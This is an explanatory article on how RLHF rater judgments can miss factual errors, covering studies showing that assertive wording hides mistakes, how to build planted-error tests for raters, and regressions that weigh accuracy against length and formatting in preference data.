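# Getting human raters to check facts instead of judging how an answer reads

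## How rater judgments train a language model, and where factual accuracy is lost

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on people's judgments of its answers. Developers pay people, known as raters, to read two answers to the same prompt and say which is better. The method suits qualities that nobody knows how to write down as a formula, such as tact or clarity. Factual accuracy, however, does not depend on a rater's opinion. If a treaty dates from 1648, a rater who judges by reading alone may well prefer an answer that gives the wrong date. Developers who want truthful models have therefore tried to get raters to check facts by giving them written instructions, time and tools.

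### From a comparison to a trained model

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow a user's questions. Next, they collect preference comparisons, in which a rater picks the better of two answers, and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, the reward. In the last step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model replaces the raters in this step, and it may score answers that no person ever reads.

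A formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, connects the comparisons to the number. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, the chance that a rater prefers A is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

This is the logistic function of the difference between the rewards. Equal rewards give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point gives the higher-scored answer about a 73% chance, and a lead of two points about 88%. Adding the same constant to every reward does not change these probabilities. To fit the reward model, developers minimise the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the rater's choice, averaged over all comparisons. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), which covers the same method for a different family of generative models, describes this intuitively as adjusting the reward model's win probabilities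 until they match the win rates in the human data.

The reward model learns which answer the rater chose, but not why. Some developers ask raters how strongly they prefer an answer, but according to Lambert, common practice is to reduce even that to a chosen answer and a rejected one. A comparison in which the rater caught a false date therefore enters the calculation in the same form as one in which the rater liked the tone. Lambert also notes that the chosen answer is often only better than the alternative, and both may be wrong.

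Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) used this procedure in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* to train GopherCite, an early DeepMind system that answers factual questions and quotes a passage from the web as evidence. They had raters compare pairs of answers, fine-tuned the model on answers rated as good, fitted a reward model, trained the language model against it, and then collected ratings of the improved model's answers. They ran this cycle four times with short factual questions and twice more with questions that need an explanation. The reward model's training set contained 33,242 rated pairs. They gave the reward model only the quoted passage, not the full document, because they wanted it to score answers from the same material a human user would have. It therefore could not detect when the choice of passage was misleading.

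RLHF is now one component of this kind of training among several, according to the September 2026 edition of Lambert's book. Another is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the result. Factual prose also has right and wrong answers, but usually no simple program can tell them apart, so raters or models that imitate them tend to judge it.

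Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, identify three assumptions behind the procedure: that raters have a preference, that the task captures it, and that combining many raters' judgments recovers the true signal. They are mainly concerned with value-laden questions, on which people often have no settled opinion and form one on the spot. To detect this, they propose checking whether a rater gives the same verdict when the wording or order changes. This test can miss factual errors, because a rater can consistently prefer a confident but wrong answer, report that preference honestly, and agree with every other rater.

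### True, supported and plausible

An answer's truth, support and plausibility are easy to confuse. An answer is true if its claims match the facts, supported if the source it cites backs it, and plausible to a reader if reading it gives them no reason to doubt it.

Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, report a model answer that was plausible but false. Asked whether it is free to call an ambulance in Japan, the model answered that a call normally incurs a fee. This is believable to a reader from a country where patients are billed for ambulances, but according to a Japanese source, users currently pay nothing.

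Support is a stricter standard than plausibility, and GopherCite's raters applied both. Menick and colleagues told them to mark an answer as plausible if it would be a reasonable reply in a conversation, and as supported if the quoted evidence was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. On a filtered set of short factual questions, raters found the best version's answers both plausible and supported 80% of the time. Yet the model was no more truthful on TruthfulQA, a test made of questions that tempt models into false answers. The researchers' explanation is that a document can support an answer without being true, as a passage about a fictional world can. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) makes the same point about citations in general, noting that a wrong answer can carry a correct citation if the cited document is itself false.

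A true statement may also come with a citation that does not support it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out scientific work, lists citations that do not support what the system reports as a characteristic failure of programs that write literature reviews. A rater who opens the link will reject such a statement even though it is true.

Researchers cannot simply compare raters' verdicts with the truth, so in practice they compare them with better-supported judgments. Niwa and colleagues accepted evidence only from a fixed list of web domains, such as government sites and established newspapers, that an outside institution had vetted. They had three professional annotators judge each claim as of a stated date. Even so, 29% of their 1,913 claims were labeled "not enough information" because the annotators could not settle them from the pages they had. A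 rater under pressure to choose would have had to judge those claims on something other than those pages.

### Errors that raters miss and errors that they forgive

A rater may prefer an answer with a factual error because they missed the error, or because they noticed it but gave more weight to the answer's thoroughness or friendliness. The second choice isn't necessarily a mistake. The reward model receives the same verdict in both cases, but better sources only help the rater who missed the error, not one who saw it and thought it minor.

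Overall ratings often don't show whether raters missed an error or noticed it and gave it little weight. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of raters score answers from 1 to 5 for overall quality and another group mark specific errors in the same answers. They then estimated how much each type of error lowered the score, and found that factual errors lowered it much less than a refusal to answer did. Because the people who gave the scores didn't mark the errors, some of them may have noticed a false statement and given it little weight, while others may have missed it. The study also found that a confident tone makes factual errors harder to notice, which is a reason to suspect that some scorers missed them.

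Conscientious raters miss factual errors mostly because the evidence is outside the answer. A competent reader can judge fluency just by reading, but to check a fact, the rater has to pick out the claim, find a source, decide whether to trust it, locate the relevant passage and compare it with the claim. Hosking and colleagues, drawing on earlier research on crowdwork, note that annotators look for shortcuts and so tend to judge by superficial properties. In their own data, raters agreed with each other far more on whether an answer was a refusal (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement) than on whether it contained a factual error (0.64). Hosking and colleagues attribute this difference partly to the work that checking takes.

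Checking facts takes much longer than comparing answers. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), a study that compares ways of collecting human quality judgments, the median comparison took 1.92 minutes. Niwa and colleagues' annotators needed about three minutes per claim, and the average answer contained 11.3 claims. One person would therefore spend about 34 minutes on an answer and more than an hour on a pair, roughly 35 times as long as the median comparison. The ratio is rough because the two studies set different tasks and Niwa's annotators also had to copy out the passage they relied on. However, they were given up to ten web pages for each claim, so they didn't have to search. Checking cost about 2.50 US dollars per claim for each annotator, or about 57 dollars for a pair of average length.

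A rater could save time by checking only the claims that directly answer the question. These made up a quarter of the total, about three per answer. But of the 250 claims that the evidence refuted, only 70 were of this kind. Someone who took the shortcut would have passed over 72% of the known errors. (The questions came from misinformation on Japanese social media and many of the models were several years old, so the number of errors says little about current models. That false details hide in the supporting material seems less likely to have changed.)

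### An illustrative comparison

An example with invented answers and numbers shows how detection and weighting combine. A rater sees two answers to the earlier ambulance question. One is correct and plain: "I think it is free." The other is wrong and assertive, and explains in three well-written sentences how the fee works.

Let d be the chance that the rater notices the error. Let w be the chance that a rater who has noticed it picks the correct answer. Let s be the chance that a rater who has not noticed it picks the assertive answer. The correct answer can win through a rater who notices and acts on it, which has probability dw, or through a rater who notices nothing and happens to prefer the plain answer, which has probability (1 − d)(1 − s). Altogether:

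P(correct answer wins) = dw + (1 − d)(1 − s)

Suppose that 40% of raters notice the error (d = 0.4), 90% of those raters choose the correct answer (w = 0.9), and 70% of the raters who miss the error choose the wrong answer (s = 0.7). The correct answer then wins with probability 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.54, only slightly better than chance.

Suppose the developer tells raters to put accuracy above everything else, and the instruction works perfectly, so that w rises to 1. The correct answer's chance rises to 0.58, which is the highest it can go while d stays at 0.4 and s at 0.7. If the developer instead leaves priorities unchanged and doubles detection to 0.8, the chance becomes 0.78. The instruction helps less because it affects only the raters who notice the error, and here most do not.

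When raters miss too many errors, their judgments can favour the wrong answer on average, which is worse than adding noise. With w = 0.9 and s = 0.7, the formula simplifies to 0.3 + 0.6d, which drops below one half when d is less than one third. Below that threshold, a reward model that fits the data well will score the wrong answer higher. Hiring more raters does not help. At d = 0.2, a single rater favours the correct answer 42% of the time, and the majority of three independent raters only 38% of the time.

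Instructions about priorities can still help where errors are easy to see but raters forgive them. With d = 0.8 and w = 0.5, for example, the correct answer wins 46% of the time, and raising w to 0.9 brings that to 78%. An instruction might also change s by persuading raters to disregard tone. If those who noticed nothing chose at random, the original 0.54 would become 0.66. Raters who read that accuracy comes first may also look harder for errors, which would raise d. The formula leaves out other things, notably raters who "notice" an error in the answer that is in fact correct, but it helps in interpreting real figures. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes pairs of long answers, similar in style, in which the researchers had planted one to three factual errors in one answer. When human annotators did not declare a tie, they chose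 the more accurate answer 76.83% of the time. If annotators who noticed an error always chose the more accurate answer and the rest guessed, they noticed one in only about 54% of those comparisons.

Existing guidelines differ in which of these quantities they can affect. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) tells raters to treat invented references, non-existent studies and fabricated statistics as critical errors that typically outweigh an answer's other merits. This instruction addresses only w, because a rater who never looks up an invented study won't know it is invented, and may even prefer the answer for citing it. Annotators in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) had a similar rule, under which length, fluency and formatting counted only between answers that were otherwise tied, but they could also see the reference answer while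 judging. This raises both w and d, but only for questions whose answers are already known.

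## Testing whether raters notice factual errors

To measure how many errors raters miss, a developer needs answers whose errors are already known. Researchers have obtained such answers by having careful checkers review real model output or by inserting false statements into it. In most of these experiments, people missed a large share of the errors, but the share depends heavily on the answer's wording and the reader's task.

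### Confident wording hides errors

Hosking and colleagues ran two experiments. They concluded from the first that factual errors lower an overall score much less than refusals do. That experiment used 900 texts: news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides by four language models, along with reference texts written by people. Crowdworkers saw two texts at a time. The group that marked errors looked for ten types, including bad grammar, repetition, self-contradiction and factual error.

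The instructions told the error raters to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but probably few did so thoroughly. They earned 0.60 pounds per pair, and median pay across the experiments was above 13 pounds an hour. If that median also holds for the error raters, half of them finished a pair in under 2.8 minutes, which is about how long Niwa's annotators needed for a single claim.

The raters were paying some attention, however. When Hosking and colleagues mixed in texts that belonged to a different request, raters scored these below the other text in the pair more than 97% of the time. But they also marked the misplaced texts as less factual, although they were told to judge facts regardless of the request. The researchers suspect that raters form a first impression of a text and then assume that a bad one contains errors. A rater who marks a "factual error" may therefore have disliked the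 text rather than found a false statement in it.

Agreement between raters was lower for factual errors than for refusals. Even high agreement wouldn't show that the raters were right, because raters who all overlook the same false date agree perfectly. Crowdworkers marked factual errors in 8.3% of the human-written texts, a higher rate than in the texts from any of the four models. Without an independent check, nobody can tell whether the human writers were careless or the raters were mistaken.

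The second experiment added such a check and varied the tone. Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make the model's answers cautious and uncertain, authoritative and persuasive, simple in language, or complex in language. A baseline had none of these instructions. They collected 1,500 outputs from five models, and this time another group of raters also judged how assertive and complex each output was. Because an instruction about tone might also change how many mistakes a model makes, the researchers checked 300 examples for each error type themselves.

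The table gives the percentage of answers in which crowdworkers and researchers found a factual error, leaving out refusals. The researchers calculated the gaps before rounding.

| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 4.3 | 20.3 | 16.1 |
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 | 5.4 |
| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 | 22.3 |
| Simple language | 5.1 | 25.0 | 19.9 |
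| Complex language | 4.4 | 18.6 | 14.3 |

Crowdworkers found fewer than a third as many errors in assertive answers as in cautious ones, while the researchers found about twice as many in the assertive answers. A developer who relied on the crowd would have wrongly concluded that the instruction to be assertive produced more factual answers. Complex language had no comparable effect, as the crowd found about the same number of errors in simple and complex answers.

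Dividing the crowd's rate by the researchers' rate gives the largest share of wrong answers that the crowd could have flagged, assuming every answer it flagged was really wrong. That share is 21% at baseline, 57% for cautious answers and 9% for assertive ones. These figures are based on pooled verdicts, which make detection look worse than it was for individual raters. In the first experiment, each text received four judgments and the majority decided, with a tie counting as half. If the second experiment used the same rule, and each of four raters independently noticed 30% of the errors, the pooled verdict would flag only about 22%.

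Looking things up would not have prevented all of these misses. Hosking and colleagues also counted answers that misrepresented the request, for example by changing a detail of the article they were supposed to summarise. Raters could check for this using the text on their screen, but the crowd found the error in only 2.6% of assertive answers, while the researchers found it in 19.3%. For repetition, which raters can spot just by reading the answer, the figures were 1.2% and 10.5%. Assertive wording therefore seems to make people read less critically in general, and a search engine would only help raters who had become suspicious enough to use it.

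The direction of the effect is fairly credible, but its size is not well established. The people who suspected a bias also supplied the expert labels, which they describe as not strictly unbiased. The sample is also small, with 300 examples split across five conditions, or about 60 in each. The published percentages are consistent with 6 wrong answers out of 48 under the cautious instruction and 14 out of 57 under the assertive one. Those counts give a rough 95% interval of 2 to 32 points for the 17-point difference between the two gaps.

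The cautious instruction changed more than the tone of the answers. Models refused 24% of requests under it, compared with 3.5% at baseline, and the remaining answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims. Raters may find errors more easily in a short answer, whatever its tone. The models also all date from 2023.

### Programmers, lay readers and physicians

*Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023) gave people much better conditions for checking. Twelve programmers, eleven of them students, compared ChatGPT's answers to programming questions with answers written by people on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site. ChatGPT, using GPT-3.5, had answered five of the eight questions incorrectly. Participants could search the web, read documentation and run the code, but they could not look up the question on Stack Overflow or put it to ChatGPT. They had 20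 minutes and got through five questions on average, or about four minutes per pair of answers.

All twelve participants tested some code, but they recognised incorrect answers as incorrect only 60.66% of the time. Seven said that thorough, readable explanations had persuaded them, and six blamed their own lack of expertise. Kabir and colleagues found no significant link between familiarity with a topic and overlooking errors, but with twelve people only a strong link would have shown up. They observed that participants often missed errors when checking meant running code in a development environment or reading long documentation.

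Participants preferred ChatGPT's answer in 34.82% of the 56 rated pairs, and 77.27% of those preferred answers were incorrect. The second figure is less bad than it sounds, because ChatGPT had been wrong on five of the eight questions. If participants had ignored correctness and rated all eight questions equally often, about 62.5% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred would still have been incorrect. With only about 20 preferred answers, the difference comes to three answers, which is too few to conclude much from. The correctness ratings are more useful. Participants noticed a good deal, though not enough, and gave the human answers an average of 4.41 out of 5 and ChatGPT's 3.21.

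Only some of these errors were false facts. Among the incorrect answers in the researchers' larger sample of 517, 54% showed a misunderstanding of the question, 36% contained a factual error, and some had both problems. Noticing a misunderstanding takes a different skill from noticing a factual error.

Planting errors allows a more specific measurement. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, which is mainly about AI judges, used 100 questions from LongFact, a collection of prompts that call for long factual answers. GPT-4o mini wrote two answers of roughly five or eight sentences to each question. The researchers planted errors in one answer by changing names, numbers or dates, and corrected any obvious errors they saw in the other. Three non-expert raters judged the pairs.

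The success rate of 76.83% given earlier leaves out ties, which made up 18% of the judgments. The share of all judgments that were right is

0.82 × 0.7683 = 0.63

Raters were wrong in another 19% of comparisons. A developer who drops ties and reports 77% accuracy is describing only the comparisons that raters decided. The earlier estimate that raters noticed an error 54% of the time also covers only those comparisons. If nobody who noticed an error declared a tie, raters noticed one in 0.82 × 0.54, or about 44%, of all comparisons.

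This may still overstate how well raters notice errors, because the two answers were so similar. In one published pair about the Leaning Tower of Pisa, one answer gives the tower nine storeys and the other eight. A rater who reads both can see that they conflict and look up just that detail. Two ordinary answers often mention different facts, so raters have no such conflict to alert them to an error. Some labels may also be wrong, because the researchers corrected only the obvious errors in the supposedly better answer. They therefore describe the altered one as "(likely) less factually correct", and some raters may have been marked wrong for noticing a genuine mistake.

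A study of physicians suggests that expertise does not guarantee detection either. According to PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the physicians could edit any draft before "sending" it. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that they sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts without any edits and that 13 to 15 participants did not deal with the errors adequately. If that range refers to each of the four drafts, only 25% to 35% of the physicians fully corrected a given error. All but one sent at least one erroneous reply, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Yet 75% of the participants considered the drafts safe. Editing a draft is not the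 same as comparing two answers, but like working raters, the physicians had a job to finish, and looking for errors was only part of it.

People can do much better when spotting false content is their only task. In *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026), a study that recorded brain activity, 27 participants each judged 120 items and averaged 84.29% accuracy. This figure isn't comparable to the other detection rates because it includes true items that participants correctly accepted. Participants were slightly less accurate on false attributes of a thing than on false relations between things, so the kind of error probably matters too.

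How wrong an answer is also seems to affect how sure people are. Participants in *Catch Me if You Search* (2025) judged answers with no false content, minor false content or major false content. They were most confident about the accurate answers and least confident about those with minor errors. Some raters who fail to reject a subtly wrong answer may therefore have doubts that a forced choice between two answers doesn't record.

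Today's leading models probably make fewer and subtler errors than GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o mini did, and little published evidence shows how often ordinary raters catch them. The older percentages are therefore a reason to test raters, but they can't replace the test.

### Building a planted-error test

A developer can test whether raters notice errors by using the same raters, screen and kind of question that will produce the training data. Someone first verifies every claim in a set of answers from the developer's own model. A writer then makes a wrong version of each answer by changing one fact. For example, if an answer says correctly that the Suez Canal opened in 1869, the wrong version could say 1859. Construction began that year, so a reader may associate it with the canal, which makes it easier to mistake for the right answer than a random year. A second person then confirms that the changed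 statement is false and that everything else is true.

Next, the writer words each version both cautiously and assertively. For example, "I believe the canal opened in 1869, but I may be wrong" and "The canal opened in 1869" contain the same fact. The hidden instructions that Hosking and colleagues used could not guarantee the same content, because a model told to be cautious also wrote less. Pairing a true version with a false one, each in either tone, gives four kinds of pair.

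| Correct answer | Wrong answer | Effect of tone on the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Cautious | None between the two answers |
| Assertive | Assertive | None between the two answers, but both may discourage checking |
| Cautious | Assertive | Favours the wrong answer |
| Assertive | Cautious | Favours the correct answer |

If raters do equally well on all four, tone is not a problem. If they do well on the first and fourth but badly on the third, they are following tone where it conflicts with accuracy. The two answers in a pair should come from separate drafts, as in the LongFact data. If they are identical apart from one date, the rater can find the discrepancy just by comparing them. Each rater should also see a given question only once, because seeing it again would reveal what had changed.

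The test pairs then go into the normal queue unlabeled. They should be rare, because a rater who often finds false dates will start looking for them, and the test will then measure more vigilance than the rater has in ordinary work. In the physicians' study, 4 of 18 drafts were wrong, which is a high proportion if the real tool errs less often. One test pair in every twenty comparisons is a reasonable compromise, although no experiment cited here has established the best proportion.

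A preference alone does not show whether the rater noticed the error. Asking "Did you see a factual error?" after every comparison would show this, but it would also change how raters approach the next comparison. Hosking and colleagues found that checking for specific errors shifts people's overall scores. It is safer to split the work as they did, with one group only giving preferences and a second group of similar raters marking errors in the same answers. Because the second group knows to look for errors, its result is best treated as an upper estimate of how often the first group notices them.

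Raters who mark errors should copy out the statement they think is false. If they only answer "yes" when asked whether there is an error, they could be expressing a general dislike of the answer, as the misplaced texts in Hosking's first experiment suggest. Someone then has to decide whether the copied statement is the planted one, which can be hard. In *FLAWS* (2025), where language models tried to find errors inserted into scientific papers, human annotators disagreed on 32 of 285 such decisions (11%).

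The test also needs answers with no error in them. A rater who marks every answer as false would detect every planted error and be useless. Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that psychologists use to study perception, combines both kinds of result:

sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

Sensitivity is z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of wrong answers that the rater flags and F is the share of correct answers that the rater flags. The function z converts a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve (50% becomes 0, and 84% becomes about 1). If raters flag 69% of wrong answers and 31% of correct ones when the wording is cautious, but 50% and 16% when it is assertive, detection falls by 19 points while sensitivity stays at about 1.0. The raters can still tell true from false equally well, but they are more willing to accept any answer when the wording is assertive.

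Raters who have become too trusting may only need a stricter standard, but those who cannot tell true from false need more evidence. The rates Hosking and colleagues published do not distinguish these problems, because they do not show whether the crowd flagged the same answers as the researchers.

Results for the test pairs should give the percentages of correct choices, wrong choices and ties separately. A single combined figure would hide the difference between a group that often admits it can't tell and a group that guesses.

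### How many judgments the test needs

Small tests invite false reassurance. Suppose that raters catch 75% of errors in cautious answers and 60% in assertive ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of judgments needed in each condition is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates. The value 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. Inserting the rates gives

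n = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.1875) / 0.15² ≈ 149

So the test needs about 150 independent judgments per condition. Smaller differences take more judgments to detect, about 350 per condition to tell 60% from 70% and almost 1,500 to tell 60% from 65%.

Collecting 150 judgments on each of the four kinds of pair makes 600 in total. At the median of 1.92 minutes per comparison in *JudgmentBench*, they would take about 19 hours. If test pairs make up one in twenty comparisons, the whole batch must contain 12,000 comparisons, but the developer needs the other 11,400 for training anyway.

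That calculation assumes the judgments are independent. Ten judgments from one careful person will resemble each other and carry less information than judgments from ten people. A standard correction multiplies the required number by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of judgments per rater and ρ is the correlation between judgments by the same rater. With ten judgments each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so 150 becomes 285. The same problem arises when many raters judge the same few planted errors, because one very obvious error can then raise the whole result. The LongFact raters made around 300 judgments, but on only 100 pairs. Giving every rater both cautious and assertive pairs recovers some of the lost information, because each rater's judgments of the two types can then be compared.

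Too little data can also make raters look worse than they are. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) had people read AI-written explanations of how a software agent behaves. It found no significant relationship between whether an explanation contained false content and whether participants thought it did, and concluded that participants could not detect false content. But the estimate was very imprecise. False content multiplied the odds that participants suspected it by 1.62, and the reported standard error implies a 95% interval from about 0.25 to about 10. With an interval that wide, participants may have been unable to detect false content or quite good at it.

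### When planted errors mislead

A planted-error test measures how well raters catch planted errors, which are often easier to catch than the errors a model makes by itself. A writer in a hurry changes a number so that it contradicts the next sentence, or swaps one famous name for another. The model's own mistakes come from what it has learned and tend to fit the text around them.

Software that detects false answers provides indirect evidence that a good score on one source of errors may not carry over to another. In *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), simple detectors picked out the false answer in 88% to 97% of pairs from a benchmark that a language model was instructed to write, where guessing would give 50%. The same detectors scored only 69% to 78% on false answers written by people. They work by comparing numerical representations of a question and its answers,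 so we can't infer much about human raters from the size of the drop.

Quality control can also distort a test. *FLAWS* used language models to insert errors into papers and then filtered out unsuitable ones, including errors that were too easy. One filtering step removed nearly all the implementation errors, which changed the mix of error types. Similarly, if a developer discards every planted error that two colleagues disagree about, the clear-cut errors will remain and raters will seem better at catching errors than they are.

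One precaution is to plant the kinds of errors that occur naturally. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) sorted the errors in published correction notices into categories and then built artificial errors to match. A developer could do the same with errors that fact-checkers have found in the model's recent answers, keeping the proportions. For example, if most of the model's errors are wrong attributions, most of the planted errors should be too.

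Answers that supposedly contain no errors also need checking. For *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025), researchers re-examined 500 summaries that human annotators of an earlier dataset had judged consistent with their source. They asked a language model to suggest as many possible errors as it could, reviewed the suggestions themselves, and found inconsistencies in 128 of the summaries, about a quarter. If a test's "correct" answers contain hidden errors at a similar rate, raters who catch them will be counted as raising false alarms.

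Planting false statements doesn't test whether raters notice omissions. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, warns that omissions may be especially hard to spot, because the reader has to recognise that something is absent. An answer about a medicine can be accurate in every sentence and still leave out a dangerous interaction. Raters who score 90% on planted false statements could miss most omissions like this. Developers can also plant omissions, by deleting a necessary warning from a verified answer, but should score them separately.

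The best check on a planted-error test is a sample of the model's natural errors, which takes a long time to collect. If one answer in twenty contains an error, finding 150 wrong answers means fact-checking about 3,000. Niwa's figures imply 34 minutes per answer, or 1,700 hours in total. AI assistance can reduce the work, as long as people confirm what it finds. For *JuICE* (2026), a benchmark of cultural and linguistic errors in model answers, native speakers and two AI judges, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, marked errors in the same answers, partly so that the models would catch what the people missed. The researchers kept an error only if every human validator agreed that it was one. This makes the labels reliable but probably favours errors that are easy to recognise.

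Even 50 natural errors, mixed into the queue the same way as the planted ones, would give a rough idea of how much the catch rates differ. If raters catch 75% of the planted errors but only half of the natural ones, the planted test can still show whether a new instruction or a longer time limit improves detection. The 75% figure should not be used to estimate how many errors got into the training data.

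## Measuring how much accuracy counts against length, tone and formatting

A planted-error test measures how often raters notice a false statement, but not how much the false statement reduces an answer's chance of being chosen when that answer is also longer, friendlier or better laid out than its rival. To estimate that effect, a developer can collect raters' choices between answers that differ in several ways at once and use a regression to work out how much each difference contributed to the choices.

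### From choices to an exchange rate

The developer first has to measure each answer. Fact-checkers count its errors, a program counts its words, headings and lists, and people who don't know which answers won score how assertive it sounds. The regression then extends the Bradley-Terry model by replacing the difference between two rewards with a weighted sum:

log(P / (1 − P)) = −β₁ΔE + β₂ΔL + β₃ΔT + β₄ΔF

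P is the chance that a rater chooses answer A over answer B. Each Δ is A's value minus B's for errors (E), length in hundreds of words (L), assertiveness of tone (T) and formatting (F). The left side is the log-odds of choosing A, which is zero when both answers are equally likely to be chosen. Developers fit the weights to the raters' choices, as they do for a reward model.

Dividing one weight by another shows how much of one feature offsets the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one error lowers the log-odds of winning by 0.8 and 100 extra words raise them by 0.4. The error alone would cut an even chance of winning to 31%, and the extra words alone would raise it to 60%. Since 0.8 / 0.4 = 2, it takes 200 extra words to offset one error, so an answer with one more error and 200 more words than its rival would win half the time.

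An exchange rate is less certain than the weights used to calculate it. If the standard errors here were 0.2 for the error weight and 0.1 for the length weight, and the two estimates were independent, a rough 95% interval would run from 60 to 340 words. If fact-checkers mark some true statements as errors at random, the estimated penalty for an error shrinks and the exchange rate comes out too low.

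The rate also depends on how the developer measures length. With a plain word count, 100 extra words count as much for a 900-word answer as for a 50-word one. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes an alternative for Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors choose between answers from two anonymous models. This method divides the difference in length by the combined length of both answers. Answers of 20 and 40 tokens (words or pieces of words) then differ by 0.33, and answers of 500 and 520 tokens by 0.02. This is probably closer to how people read, but the number of words that offsets an error then varies with the length of the answers.

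The error weight depends on how often raters notice errors and how heavily they penalize the ones they notice. A penalty of 0.8 log-odds means that the correct answer wins 69% of otherwise equal pairs. Raters would produce that result if they noticed every error but still chose the incorrect answer 31% of the time. They would also produce it if they noticed just under half of the errors, chose the correct answer 90% of the time when they did, and otherwise guessed. In the second case, a noticed error carries a penalty of about 2.2 log-odds, equivalent to 550 words of length. The developer needs the detection rate from a planted-error test to know which case is closer.

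Confounding is a bigger problem. Longer answers usually make more claims, so they have more chances to be wrong. If 100 extra words bring 0.2 errors on average and the developer leaves errors out of the regression, the length weight includes the penalty for those errors and falls from 0.4 to roughly 0.24. Longer answers also tend to be more useful, which raises the length weight. If 0.3 of the 0.4 comes from relevant information in the extra words, padding adds only 0.1 per 100 words, and it would take 800 words of padding to offset an error.

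Omitting a variable from a regression can greatly change the weights of the others. In LMSYS's regression, lists had a weight of 0.111 when formatting was included without length, but only 0.031 once length was added. Answers with more lists were presumably longer as well, so most of the apparent preference for lists was a preference for length or for something that comes with it. LMSYS warns that length may in turn be a proxy for quality, for example when an answer to a reasoning question spells out its steps.

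### What ratings and votes reward in practice

People say they value accuracy highly. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compares such statements with the ratings the same people give, using PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Participants first rated how important various qualities of an AI's answers were to them, then held several conversations with chatbots. At the start of each conversation, up to four models answered the same prompt, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 1,396 participants and 29,347 answers from 21 models.

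On average, participants rated the importance of factual and informative answers at 88.7 out of 100, just behind helpfulness at 89.6. Chen and colleagues then compared answers to the same prompt, adjusting for which model wrote each one and where it appeared on the screen. An answer one standard deviation longer received 5.56 more rating points. The same increase in lists and headings went with 1.93 more points, and in refusal or disclaimer language with 2.14 fewer. These effects are modest compared with the typical gap of 52 points between a participant's highest and lowest ratings in a conversation.

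The survey asked about seven qualities, and the researchers computed a rough text measure, or proxy, for each. Adding these proxies to the regression raised the share of variation it explained from 19.5% to 22.6%. When the researchers instead added five features that the survey had not asked about, including length, formatting and refusal language, the share rose to 23.1%. Those five features were therefore at least as strongly tied to the ratings as the proxies were, though the difference is small.

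The results don't show that participants cared less about facts than they claimed, because the proxy for factuality doesn't measure accuracy. It counts numbers and capitalised words per 100 words, excluding words that begin a sentence. A wrong date therefore scores as well as the right one, and an invented study with an author and a year scores better than an admission of doubt. The proxy was almost unrelated to how factual participants thought an answer was. Length was a better predictor, but the survey item asked about "factual and informative" answers, and a longer answer may well deserve a higher score for being informative. Nobody fact-checked the answers, so the data can't show how much extra length would make up for an error in participants' ratings.

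The study also found that participants who gave a quality relatively high priority tended to favour models that other participants had perceived as strong on that quality, which suggests that the stated priorities had some bearing on their choices. However, this result concerns perceived accuracy, and Hosking and colleagues found that assertive wording can inflate it.

Public leaderboards collect many more votes. Their operators use the same kind of regression, which they call style control, to rank models with presentation held constant. LMSYS published its first weights in August 2024, and LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* updated them in April 2025, adding weights for emoji and tone.

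| Feature | Weight, August 2024 | Weight, April 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| Headings | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.014 |

Length had by far the largest weight both times. The features are normalised, and if one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual, a weight of 0.249 means that a difference of one standard deviation raises an even chance of winning to 56%. That is enough to move a model several places when many have similar scores. In 2024, adjusting for length and formatting dropped GPT-4o mini from 6th place to 11th and lifted Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

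In LMArena's analysis, tone means friendliness rather than assertiveness. An AI classifier sorted answers from very negative to very positive, and very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of votes before any adjustment. In the full regression, the weights for tone were much smaller than the weight for length.

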